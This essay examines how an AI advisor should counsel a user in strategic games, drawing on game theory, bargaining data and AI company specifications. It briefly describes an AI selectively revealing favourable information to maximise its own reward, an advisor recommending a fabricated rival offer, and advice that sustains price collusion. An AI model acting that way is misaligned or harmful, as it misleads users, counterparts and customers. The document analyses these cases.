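# How an AI should advise a user who is playing a strategic game against others

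## What it means to advise a player in a game

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. Economists call every such situation a game, including card games, pay negotiations, auctions and choices about whether to do one's share of joint work. People now take these decisions to AI systems. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, found that people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives in roughly 6% of sampled conversations with its Claude models, and that 26% of these requests concerned work and careers.

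Suppose a candidate with a job offer of $150,000 asks an AI system whether to accept it or ask for $165,000. Her next-best job pays $130,000, so she gains $15,000 if the employer agrees and loses $20,000 if the employer withdraws the offer. If the employer has a 50% chance of agreeing and a 10% chance of withdrawing, and otherwise holds to the first offer, asking gains her $5,500 on average ($7,500 minus $2,000). If those chances are instead 20% and 25%, asking loses her $2,000 on average, so whether the AI should advise her to ask depends on how the employer is likely to respond.

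Surveys give a rough idea of how employers respond when a candidate negotiates. In *Pushing the Envelope*, Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia (2025) found that 47.6% of the US tech workers they followed who had an offer tried to negotiate, and 48.2% of those who tried got more. Withdrawals seem to be rare. Hiring managers surveyed by Einav Hart and her co-authors recalled making 26.9 offers on average over their careers and withdrawing 1.73 of them after the candidate negotiated (George Mason University, 2024). That is about 6% of all offers, but if only half of the candidates negotiated, the risk to those who did was nearer 13%. These averages can change. The job market has weakened since the tech survey, and the UCLA Anderson Review cites reports of employers taking a hard line. The averages would also change if everyone took the advice to negotiate. Cullen and colleagues encouraged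 only a negligible share of job seekers to negotiate, so employers had no reason to respond. In their model, a campaign that reached the whole market would lead employers to change both their first offers and their willingness to bargain.

An advisor that knows little about the situation has to rely on assumptions. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent four language models 80,000 queries about job candidates with the same qualifications and experience, signalling gender only through first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salary targets to the men, with gaps ranging from $1,594 (Llama 3.3 70B) to $15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Two candidates with the same record who face the same employer have the same best target, unless the employer would respond to them differently or they want different things. The queries contained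 nothing about what the candidates wanted.

### The prisoner's dilemma

A game has players, the actions each can take, and a payoff for each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player, and here it can stand for thousands of dollars. In the running example, two partners in a joint project each choose whether to cooperate (do the work they agreed on) or defect (hold back and let the other carry the project). The user is the partner who asks an AI for advice, and the counterpart is the other partner. Each cell gives the user's payoff and then the counterpart's.

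| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **User cooperates** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **User defects** | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the counterpart cooperates, the user gets 5 by cooperating and 7 by defecting. If the counterpart defects, the user gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what a player expects the others to do. If the counterpart cooperates with probability *p*, the expected payoff from defecting is 1 + *p* higher than from cooperating. This difference is always positive, so the user does not need a forecast to know that defecting is the best response.

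The counterpart has the same payoffs and defects too, so both get 2. This pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium, a set of actions, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own action. Both would have got 5 if both had cooperated. Economists call a game a social dilemma when each player gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate than if none do.

Giving each partner a competent advisor does not help. Each advisor recommends defecting and is right that this is better for its user, but each user ends up 3 worse off than if both advisors had recommended cooperating.

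The argument depends only on the order of the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game as one in which the lone defector does best, followed by the mutual cooperators, the mutual defectors, and the lone cooperator (here 7 > 5 > 2 > 1). In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times, and the two did not defect in every round. The mathematician John Nash replied that this did not show how a rational person would play it once. He also described how cooperating until the other player defects, and then defecting for good, can sustain cooperation when the game has no fixed last round. With the payoffs above, a player who defects against that strategy gains 2 at once and loses 3 in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good as long as the chance of another round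 is at least 40%. An advisor therefore needs to know whether the partners will meet again.

### Four other games

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but many people refuse offers they find insulting, so the best proposal depends on how the particular responder would react.

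Price bargaining involves a buyer, a seller and one item. Each side has a reservation price, the worst price at which it would still rather deal than walk away. If the seller would take as little as $60 and the buyer would pay as much as $100, every price in between leaves both better off. Together they gain $40 from the deal, and the price determines how they split it. Usually neither side knows the other's reservation price, and each has a reason to misstate its own.

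In a first-price sealed-bid auction, bidders submit their bids without seeing anyone else's, and the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. A bidder who values the item at $100 and bids $100 gains nothing by winning. A lower bid gives her a profit if she wins but makes winning less likely, and how much lower she should bid depends on how her rivals bid.

The public goods game is a social dilemma for a group. Suppose four players have $10 each and choose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. A dollar in the pot returns only 50 cents to the player who put it there, so each player's best response is to keep everything. Each player ends with $10 if everyone keeps everything and $20 if everyone gives everything, but a lone player who keeps the $10 while the others give theirs ends with $25.

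### How helping the user can hurt others

Advice can just move money from the counterpart to the user. Suppose the seller with a limit of $60 and the buyer with a limit of $100 would have settled at $80, but good advice gets the seller $90. The seller gains $10, the buyer loses $10, and their joint gains are still $40. It is debatable whether this wrongs the buyer, since people have long hired negotiators to do it.

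The same demand for $90 can also reduce the joint gains. If the buyer, offended or suspicious, walks away one time in four, the seller's expected gain is three quarters of $30, or $22.50, which still beats the $20 from settling at $80. The buyer's expected gain falls from $20 to $7.50. On average, the advice earns the user an extra $2.50, costs the buyer $12.50, and loses a quarter of the deal's value. In the prisoner's dilemma, a user who defects on a cooperating counterpart gains 2, while the counterpart loses 4.

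A game can also affect outsiders, who make no moves in it. Suppose two shops each sell 10 units of a product that costs them $5 a unit. Competition holds the price at $6, and each shop earns $10. If both charge $8 and the customers keep buying, each shop earns $30 and the customers together pay $40 more. For the shops, this is a good outcome to a social dilemma, because either could have taken all the customers by slightly undercutting the other. Economists call this collusion, which is cooperation among sellers or bidders that raises their profits at the expense of those they trade with. Whether an advisor should want its user to cooperate therefore depends on whether the cooperation harms outsiders, which a table of the players' payoffs doesn't show.

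All of these are externalities, costs or benefits that a choice imposes on someone who did not make it. Some are harder to see than a higher price. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied groups of three people who traded coloured chips that each valued differently. When two of them trade, their chips change, and so do the trades open to the third. Every offer also reveals something about the private values of the player who makes it. These effects can help or harm the other players.

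Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the failures of interacting AI systems differently, into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate although others would rather they did not. Destroyed joint gains mostly fall under conflict, and harm to outsiders mostly falls under collusion. The plain transfer from buyer to seller fits none of the three categories, presumably because it isn't a failure when one side bargains better than the other. Hammond and colleagues also point out that aligning each AI with its own user is not enough to prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge. The two partners, each with a competent advisor, are a small example of this.

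### Advisor, delegate and mediator

An advisor recommends an action and leaves the decision to the user, whereas a delegate acts for the user without asking for approval of each move. Zhu and colleagues gave their players access in turn to an advisor, a delegate and a coach, which criticises a move the player has already drafted. All three used the same language model, so they differed in how the person and the machine divided the decision. This division also affects the counterpart. A seller who is advised to demand $90 can think about the buyer and ask for $85 instead, but a delegate may demand the $90 before the seller hears of it.

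Unlike a mediator, who works for both sides, an advisor hears from only one. A mediator can privately ask the seller and the buyer for their limits, learn that the seller would accept as little as $60 and the buyer would pay up to $100, and propose $80. An advisor to the seller must guess the buyer's limit, and the buyer can't correct what the seller has told the advisor. Anthropic suggests that hearing only one side is part of what makes it hard for Claude to stay neutral when people push back on its advice about their relationships. Much of the disagreement about good advice is about how far an advisor should act like a mediator when only one party has asked for its help.

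### Why economists model the AI as an agent

Economic models have mostly treated AI as a technology that lowers people's costs or gives them better information. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) argues that the AI a player consults is often better modelled as an economic agent, much like a human consultant. The AI has information the user lacks, can choose among many possible answers, and has something like preferences as a result of its training. Those preferences may differ from the user's, and the user does not control them.

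The model starts from an ordinary game and gives each player an AI. The user and the AI exchange messages, and then the user acts. The user's payoff is *u*(*a*, *ω*) − *c*(*τ*), where *a* is the actions of all the players, *ω* is the state of the world, *τ* is the transcript of the conversation, and *c*(*τ*) is how much the conversation itself reduces the user's payoff. The AI's payoff is *v*(*τ*, *ω*), which does not include the actions, so it depends on the advice the AI gives and not on what results from that advice.

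That gap can make even truthful advice worthless. In one of their examples, a user chooses between a safe product worth 0 and a risky one with two features, each equally likely to be good or bad. The risky product is worth 2 if both features are good and −1 otherwise, so its average value is −1/4. The AI knows both features but can reveal only one, and it is rewarded for how much this improves the user's prospects, as judged at that moment. Revealing a bad feature changes nothing, since the user would have bought the safe product anyway. Revealing a good feature makes the risky product look as if it were worth 1/2 on average. So the AI reveals a good feature whenever there is one, which happens three times out of four. A user who understands this learns only that at least one feature is good, and the risky product is then worth exactly 0 on average, the same as the safe one. A developer could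 avoid this particular problem by having users judge the advice after they have seen the outcome.

In another of the paper's examples, an AI's help hurts the user even though their interests don't conflict. A professor recommends students, half of them strong and half typical, to an employer who wants only the strong ones. The effort of writing a strong letter lowers the professor's payoff by 4, and a hire raises it by 10 if the student is strong and 6 if the student is typical. In equilibrium, the professor writes strong letters for every strong student and half of the typical ones, the employer hires two thirds of the students with strong letters, and the professor's expected payoff is 4/3. Suppose an AI then reduces the effort of writing a strong letter from 4 to 1. If the employer kept hiring at the same rate, the professor would write strong letters for everybody. The employer therefore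 hires only one in six students with strong letters, and the professor's expected payoff falls to 1/3. The professor is worse off because the AI makes strong letters less convincing, and the professor cannot credibly promise not to use it.

Later models add more players. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an advisor knows that the client may also consult a personal AI, and adjusts the recommendation to offset that AI's influence. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), the user talks to several AIs whose designers each have their own aims. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) treats the providers of the guidance as players in their own game.

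If an advisor acts on something like preferences, its designers have to decide which ones to give it. There are four competing views. The first is that the advisor should serve only the user and recommend whatever gives the user the highest payoff, given what the other players are likely to do. The second keeps this aim but sets moral and legal limits on the means, so the advisor will not help with fraud or price-fixing. The third is that the advisor should weigh everyone's interests by multiplying the other players' payoffs by a number λ, the welfare weight, and adding them to the user's. The fourth applies to a common advisor, one AI system that advises many players who may meet each other in the same game. On this view, the advisor should choose its advice as a policy, judging each recommendation by what happens when everyone in the same position receives it.

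## The view that the advisor should serve only the user

On the first view, the advisor serves only its user and gives the counterpart's payoff no weight of its own. The candidate with the $150,000 job offer shows the appeal of this view. If the employer agrees to $165,000, the extra $15,000 moves from the employer to her. An advisor that valued the employer's dollars as much as hers would see no gain in that transfer, only the risk that the employer withdraws the offer and she loses $20,000. It would tell her not to ask, no matter how likely the employer was to agree.

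### The case for loyalty

The user makes the decision, so she should decide how generous to be. Suppose a seller's best asking price is $90, and she wants to take off $5 out of consideration for the buyer. If her advisor has already taken off $5 for the same reason without telling her, she asks for $80 and gives up twice what she intended. If the advisor instead reports $90 and leaves the deduction to her, she can see how much her generosity costs.

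Good advice also depends on what the user is willing to disclose. The seller's advisor needs to know that she would accept as little as $60. If she suspects that it will use this to help the buyer, she has a reason to say $75 instead. The advisor will then tell her to refuse a final offer of $70, which would have gained her $10. *AI loyalty* (2020) makes this argument for assistants that put the user's interests first, as doctors, therapists and lawyers do for their clients. Users who trust such an assistant tell it more, which lets it serve them better.

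The counterpart is also free to get advice. Courts work this way: each side has an advocate, and nobody expects either advocate to argue for the other side. If the seller's advisor softens the seller's demands for the buyer's sake while the buyer's advisor concedes nothing, the buyer gains from both. This argument is weaker when the counterpart has no advisor, and it doesn't apply to outsiders, who have no move to take advice on. It also fails in the prisoner's dilemma, where both partners get 2 instead of 5 if each has a loyal advisor.

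Another argument for this view is fairness. Large employers, insurers and landlords already pay for expert advice, and most of the people who deal with them can't afford to. A cheap advisor that takes the user's side narrows that gap, whereas one that gives equal weight to both sides would leave much of it.

The law already has a model for this kind of relationship in the fiduciary, someone such as a trustee or lawyer who must act in another person's interest. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the law of agency to AI systems, and under that law an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit "in all matters connected with the agency relationship". In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that the companies that run AI assistants owe their regular users four fiduciary duties: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. In Lange's view, companies take on these duties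 by designing assistants that present themselves as acting for the user, which invites people to rely on them. Loyalty forbids a company from putting its own or third parties' interests ahead of the user's, and a company can breach it without harming anyone. Lange compares this to a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she personally profits from. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because her judgment was compromised.

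It is less clear how far this supports the first view. Lange mainly worries about companies that trade their users' interests for engagement or revenue, and takes no position on conflicts between users and the rest of society. The duty of candour clearly rules out an advisor that secretly slants its advice in the counterpart's favour, but it less clearly rules out one that tells the user it will consider the counterpart too, since that user can look for another advisor. Lange also leaves open what a company owes to two users whose interests conflict. A law firm can turn away the second client, but an AI company may be advising the buyer and the seller at the same time.

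Loyalty also requires more than following instructions. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines loyalty in terms of the user's best interests, because instructions to an AI are always incomplete. A loyal advisor therefore has to find out what the user wants and work out which action is most likely to achieve it.

### Equilibrium, forecast or guarantee

An advisor could choose that action by any of three rules. It could recommend the user's part in a Nash equilibrium. It could forecast what the counterpart will do and recommend the best response. Or it could recommend the action whose worst possible payoff is highest. All three rules select defecting in the prisoner's dilemma (its worst payoff is 2, compared with 1 for cooperating), but in many other games they select different actions.

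Howard Raiffa, a founder of decision analysis, preferred the second rule. In *Negotiation Analysis Supplement* (2003), he distinguishes how perfectly rational people would decide, how real people do decide, and how real people could decide better. Game theory studies how perfectly rational players would decide, considering all of them at once. In much of his work, Raiffa instead gives what he calls partisan advice, which tells one player how to do better while describing the others as they really behave. This approach assumes that the others don't know the advice, which is a less safe assumption if they consult the same AI system.

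Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey defended a similar position in 1982. They argued that a player should assign probabilities to the opponents' actions, as to any other uncertain event, and then maximise expected payoff. This approach gives equilibrium no special status. The game theorist John Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that the approach ignores important information. If the players are rational and expect each other to be rational, that limits what each can reasonably expect the others to do. Harsanyi added that equilibrium can help a player form expectations even when the others are not fully rational.

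The two sides disagree less than they seem to, and *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann* called their approaches "virtually first cousins". Harsanyi's argument is about where a good forecast comes from, and an advisor can accept it whenever equilibrium predicts behaviour. *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade*, which draws on about 20,000 observations from classroom experiments, found that it often does in markets. When many buyers and sellers traded with each other, prices and quantities came close to the equilibrium. In the ultimatum game, however, an advisor that relies on equilibrium can leave its user with nothing, as the numbers below show.

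Statisticians have since turned the Kadane–Larkey approach into a procedure called adversarial risk analysis. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) describe how the advisor starts by listing what it doesn't know about the opponent's goals, beliefs and way of making decisions. It assigns probabilities to each, draws many possible opponents from them, and works out what each opponent would do. The share of these imagined opponents who choose an action is the forecast probability of that action, and the advisor recommends the best response to the whole forecast. This is harder when the opponent may be trying to predict the user too, because the advisor then has to guess what he believes about her, and perhaps what he thinks she believes about him. Experiments suggest, though, that people seldom reason more than two steps ahead in this way.

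The third rule needs no forecast. Raiffa suggests it as a starting point for a player who knows her own payoffs but very little about the other side's. Tennenholtz (2011), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, asked how much a player gives up by following it, and found that in some games the answer is nothing. In an example from the game theorist Robert Aumann, the user's payoffs are:

| | Counterpart plays left | Counterpart plays right |
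|---|---|---|
| **User plays top** | 2 | 4 |
| **User plays bottom** | 6 | 0 |

In equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal probability, and the user gets 3 on average. If the counterpart always plays right instead, her equilibrium strategy averages only 2. But if she plays top three times out of four, she averages 3, the same as in equilibrium, whatever the counterpart does.

Tennenholtz proved that, in a broad class of two-player, two-action games, the safest strategy guarantees the user as much as she would expect in equilibrium, as long as that strategy involves randomising. When the safest strategy is a single action, it can guarantee less. In one of his examples, the user's first action gives her 100 if the counterpart plays left and 40 if the counterpart plays right, while her second gives 60 or 50. The second action is the safest and guarantees 50, slightly less than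 the 52 she would average in equilibrium. She can lose much more by playing safe when the advisor has a good forecast. If the advisor knows that the counterpart plays left half the time, the first action averages 70 and the second only 55.

### What to offer in the ultimatum game

Suppose the user has to propose how to split $100 with a responder, in steps of $10. In equilibrium, if the responder cares only about money, they will accept any positive amount, so the user should offer at most $10. The guarantee rule doesn't help the user choose an offer, because the responder can refuse any of them and leave the user with $0.

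An advisor does better to forecast how the other player will respond. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, part of an economics textbook, reports how often Kenyan farmers and US students refused each offer in an experiment by Joseph Henrich and colleagues. An advisor can use these rates to estimate the proposer's expected payoff from each offer, which is the amount the proposer keeps multiplied by the chance that the responder accepts.

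| Offer | Farmers who accept | Expected payoff | Students who accept | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0% | $0 | 60% | $54.00 |
| $20 | 10% | $8.00 | 65% | $52.00 |
| $30 | 52% | $36.40 | 85% | **$59.50** |
| $40 | 96% | **$57.60** | 90% | $54.00 |
| $50 | 100% | $50.00 | 100% | $50.00 |

A user who wants only money should offer the farmers $40 and the students $30. These were also the most common offers in each group. Making the equilibrium offer of $10 instead would cost the user $5.50 on average with the students and all their earnings with the farmers.

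The best offer depends on who is responding and how much money is at stake. When the researchers ran the experiment in rural Missouri, responders were even more likely than the Kenyan farmers to refuse low offers, and almost every proposer offered half. In *Moral Emotions and Social Economic Games in Paranoia*, where the two players had sometimes contributed different amounts to the pot, responders accepted 99% of equal splits, 81% of offers of 40% and 58% of offers of 30%. At those rates, offering half of $100 earns the proposer $49.44 on average, slightly more than the $48.76 from offering $40. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen combined 75 results from ultimatum experiments and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders refused 16% of offers, but that refusals were less common when more money was at stake. An advisor should also be wary of suggesting slightly less than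 half, since people in the classroom experiments accepted exact halves more often than slightly unequal offers.

So a selfish user can have good reason to be generous, but only while the responder's refusal is a real threat. In another experiment that CORE Econ describes, two responders competed for the same offer, and the proposer needed only one of them to accept. The average accepted offer fell from 43% of the pot to 26%. For the same reason, a loyal advisor to an employer with two good applicants would recommend a lower salary.

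### What to bid in an auction

Suppose the user is bidding against three rivals in a first-price sealed-bid auction, where the winner pays her own bid. The item is worth $80 to her. She doesn't know what it is worth to each rival, but any value from $0 to $100 is equally likely. Her expected profit from a bid of *b* is (80 − *b*) times her chance of winning.

In equilibrium, each of *n* bidders bids (*n* − 1)/*n* of their value. With four bidders that is three quarters, so the user should bid $60. She then outbids any rival whose value is below $80. All three rivals have values below $80 with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, so her expected profit is $20 × 0.512, or $10.24.

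Suppose the rivals bid more aggressively, at 90% of their values. The user now beats a rival only if his value is below *b*/0.9, so her expected profit is (80 − *b*)(*b*/90)³. This is highest where 3(80 − *b*) = *b*, so her best bid is again $60. The rivals' overbidding doesn't change which bid is best because it reduces her chance of winning by the same proportion at every bid she might consider. But she now wins only 29.6% of the time, and her expected profit falls to $5.93.

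An advisor following the guarantee rule would also recommend $60 if it knows how the rivals' values are distributed and assumes that nobody bids more than the item is worth to them. In the worst case, every rival bids his full value, and the user's expected profit is $20 × 0.6³, or $4.32, which is 42% of what she would earn in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that in auctions like this one, this percentage never drops below about 37%, however many bidders there are.

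Forecasts can still be useful in auctions. If the rivals bid only half of their values, none bids more than $50, so the user can win for certain with a bid of $50 and make $30, rather than $20 with a bid of $60. The number of serious rivals also matters. If only one of the three turns up, and he still bids three quarters of his value, the user's best bid is $40, with an expected profit of $21.33 rather than the $16 from bidding $60. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) suggests estimating a rival's bid from his past bids on similar items, expert opinion or the bidder's own beliefs.

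### How well language models predict people

The training that makes a language model pleasant to consult may make it worse at forecasting. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a version that the same developer had trained further to give responses people approve of. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games: bargaining over money, negotiating a price, deciding whether to trust a seller, and playing repeated matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma. For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history so far, then measured how well the probabilities it assigned to each choice correlated with what people did.

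The base model predicted better in 213 of the 235 comparisons that met the researchers' quality thresholds. It won by 75 to 4 in bargaining, 25 to 1 in price negotiation, 32 to 4 in persuasion and 81 to 13 in the matrix games. Explicitly asking the further-trained versions to predict what a human would do, or to take a selfish point of view, didn't help them.

In games played only once, the further-trained models did better instead, winning 57 of 71 comparisons. They also won in the first round of the longer games (by 61 to 32 in bargaining). From the second round on, the base models won the bargaining comparisons by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues think the extra training pulls a model's predictions towards how people ought to behave. This does little harm in a simple one-off game, where people's choices are fairly close to the textbook answer, but more once the players have a history and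 begin to retaliate, bluff or return favours.

An AI advisor may therefore be quite good at suggesting a first offer but worse at predicting how a buyer will react after the seller has turned him down twice. This weakness matters because users are most likely to be unsure what to do in the later rounds. The study measured accuracy but not the direction of the errors, so it doesn't show whether such an advisor would be too trusting.

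There are reasons to interpret these results cautiously. All the models were open-weight, so the study provides no direct evidence about the leading closed models. The people in the experiments were playing against language models, although most had not been told so. The researchers took each prediction straight from the model's probabilities, without letting the model reason or look anything up first. An advisor that does both might perform much better. A developer could also use a base model or a statistical model of human play for the forecast, and the conversational model to find the best response and explain it.

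### When the counterpart is learning

A forecast can also go wrong because the counterpart adapts. A rival shop's pricing software, for example, may adjust to whatever the user does. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a player who faces an adaptive opponent, the learner, over many rounds. The learner follows a no-regret algorithm, so in the long run its average payoff is at least as good as it would have got from any single action played throughout. The player doesn't know the learner's payoffs but has advice that may be wrong, either a prediction of those payoffs or a simulator of the learner's behavior.

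The player is trying to find her Stackelberg strategy, the plan that gives her the highest payoff when the other side plays its best response. Without advice, the number of rounds she needs to find it can grow exponentially with the number of actions she has. With advice from a sufficiently accurate simulator, the number grows only polynomially, so good advice can make an otherwise impractical search feasible.

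The player usually can't tell whether the advice is good. Ideally, she would earn close to the Stackelberg payoff when the advice is roughly right and still have the no-regret guarantee for herself when it is wrong. In games with two actions per player, she can get both against learners that adapt quickly enough. She tries strategies slightly to either side of the recommended one, and if the learner responds differently to the two, the true Stackelberg strategy must lie between them. But Handina and colleagues proved that no method can achieve both in every game against every no-regret learner. In some games, even confirming that the advice is right takes a number of rounds at least proportional to the number of the player's actions times the number of the learner's, about as many as finding the strategy without any advice.

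A weaker guarantee is still possible. If the learner also has low regret over shorter stretches of play, and the player knows roughly how low, she can try the advice, check the results and return to a safe method if they are poor. She will then do at least as well as in one of the approximate equilibria that two no-regret learners could reach without advice, and with some learners and some advice she will do better. In a simulation of park rangers trying to catch poachers, this approach benefited from accurate predictions and limited the damage from inaccurate ones.

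An advisor loyal to the user has reason not to promise too much. A confident account of what the counterpart wants may be valuable, but the user may have no easy way to check it, and the advisor would tell her so before she risks much on it.

### What the user wants besides money

So far the user has wanted only money. Many people also care how their counterpart does, and an advisor that ignores this isn't serving them well. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple model of such preferences. A player's satisfaction is her own payoff, minus α times the amount she is behind the other player, or minus β times the amount she is ahead. If α and β are both zero, she cares only about her own payoff.

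This can explain why responders turn down money. A responder who accepts $30 out of $100 ends up $40 behind, so his satisfaction is 30 − 40α. He is better off refusing if α is above 0.75. On this model, that is true of the 48% of Kenyan farmers who refused that offer. People who dislike being ahead are harder to find, but CORE Econ reports that responders in Papua New Guinea commonly rejected offers of *more* than half. Some may have disliked the inequality, and others may not have wanted to owe a favour they could not return.

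In the running dilemma, if the user and her partner both cooperate, they get 5 each, and her satisfaction is 5. If she defects while he cooperates, she gets 7 and he gets 1, so her satisfaction is 7 − 6β. She therefore prefers to cooperate with him if β is greater than 1/3. The advisor can find out which she prefers without mentioning β, by asking whether she would rather that she and her partner each got $5,000, or that she got $7,000 and he got $1,000.

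If her partner defects, she still prefers to defect, since cooperating would leave her with less money than defecting would, and with less than her partner. Her best choice therefore depends on how likely her partner is to cooperate, which didn't matter when she cared only about money. With α and β both at 0.5, she should cooperate only if that likelihood is more than 80%. If her partner has the same preferences, two loyal advisors could both be right to recommend cooperating, but only if each expects the other side to cooperate.

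The same correction changes the advice in the ultimatum game. A selfish user should offer the Kenyan farmers $40, but a user with a β above about 0.4 should offer half.

The advisor is still serving only the user, although the arithmetic is similar to that of the third view, in which the advisor weighs everyone's interests. β describes the user's own preferences, and the advisor has to learn it from her. The advisor is no longer loyal if it assumes a β that she doesn't have, or if it assumes that she cares only about money when she has said otherwise.

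Even an entirely selfish user should consider later rounds, because her partner may punish her for defecting. Raiffa advises players in repeated dilemmas to start by cooperating, respond if provoked, and keep the punishment measured. This is gentler than the strategy Nash described, of never cooperating again after a defection, so it deters less. If the partner defects only once in return and then forgives, the user gains 2 by defecting and loses 4 in the next round, when she cooperates and he doesn't. She should then cooperate only if the chance of another round is at least 50%, compared with 40% under Nash's strategy.

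Reputation can have the same effect when the partners will never meet again. Defecting on a partner who is sure to cooperate gains the user 2, so it is a mistake if she expects to lose more than that when future partners hear about it. Sometimes honesty benefits the user even when she has no reputation to protect. Raiffa discusses a form of bargaining in which buyer and seller each submit a sealed price and trade only if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. He notes that the more one side exaggerates, the more the other benefits from being honest. Suppose they trade halfway between the two prices, and the item is worth $80 to the buyer. If the seller's price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the buyer should offer about $53. If the seller never asks for less than $25, and every price from there to $100 is equally likely, she should offer about $62.

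### What is left of the conflict

These corrections remove much of the conflict between serving the user and treating others well. But when a selfish user meets a counterpart only once, with nobody watching, the loyal advisor still recommends defecting. The corrections also don't settle how two bargainers should divide their gains. The seller who gains $2.50 on average by demanding $90 instead of $80 would be indifferent between the two prices if her β were only 1/6. If her β is zero, the advisor tells her to demand $90, which costs the buyer $12.50.

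The corrections can make things worse for outsiders. Take the two shops that could both charge $8 instead of $6. A shop that slightly undercuts the other earns almost $60 that round instead of $30, but if the price then falls to $6 for good, it earns $20 less in every later round. If the chance of another round is at least 60%, undercutting isn't profitable, and a loyal advisor would tell each shop to keep its price at $8. The shops' dislike of inequality wouldn't protect customers either, because the shops earn the same as each other and may never compare themselves with their customers.

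The first view also places no limit on how the user gets what she wants. If the seller would gain by inventing a rival buyer who has offered $95, and the buyer is unlikely to find out, then on this view the advisor should recommend the lie. Human lawyers may not lie to the other side, even though they owe their clients complete loyalty.

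## The view that the advisor should serve the user within moral and legal limits

On the second view, the advisor still takes the user's side, but it refuses to recommend or carry out certain moves, however much they would earn her. It would not tell the seller to invent a rival buyer who has offered $95, but it would still tell her to demand $90, because it does not count the buyer's loss in itself as a reason against a demand as long as she bargains fairly.

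The argument for this view starts from what the user has the right to decide. She can decide how generous to be because the money is hers, but she has no right to defraud the buyer, so she can't pass that right on to her advisor. Limits on tactics are also easier to apply than a rule that gives some weight to the buyer's payoff. An advisor can often tell whether a sentence it is drafting is false, but it may not know how much a lower price matters to a buyer it has never spoken to.

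### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Under *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic's rules for its models, Claude acts on behalf of its principals, who are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users. The other party in a negotiation is not a principal. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards that party, but "without representing their interests in the negotiation". Its standards for professional conduct include not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf.

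Anthropic also asks Claude to weigh possible harms to third parties against the benefits of helping. Claude should consider how likely and how severe the harm is, whether the people affected consented, how vulnerable they are, and whether Claude would cause the harm itself or only help someone who freely chooses to cause it. This sounds closer to the third view, on which the advisor weighs everyone's interests, but Anthropic presumably doesn't mean to include ordinary losses in bargaining. An advisor that counted every dollar the buyer pays as a harm would in effect be representing the buyer.

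OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganized in October 2026 around five values: following what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Two of the values are the main ones that concern people other than the user. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what a model does, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

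In March 2026, OpenAI said that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI considered good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

An earlier version of the Spec covers lying in more detail. By default, OpenAI (2025) wanted its models not to mislead users, developers or third parties, whether by making false statements or by withholding important information. A user could override this default only with an explicit instruction, and no user could override the rule against helping with illicit behaviour. The models also had to avoid enforcing law or morality, so a model that refused to help with a fraud would not report it either. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.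 He regretted that users can now override the principle that a model should control the side effects of its actions.

Both companies therefore hold roughly the second view, but they differ on lying. Anthropic wants Claude to almost never lie to anyone, while OpenAI's 2025 rule let the user permit some lies. These documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

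### How far people may mislead each other in negotiations

Lawyers have similar limits. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, on which most US states base their own rules, forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law to a third person while representing a client. They must also disclose a material fact if silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless their duty of confidentiality forbids disclosure. Otherwise, they generally have no duty to tell the other side relevant facts.

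According to the official comment on the rule, negotiators by convention don't ordinarily treat estimates of price or value, or a party's statements about what settlement it would accept, as statements of material fact. So a lawyer whose client would settle for $50,000 can usually say that the client wants at least $80,000.

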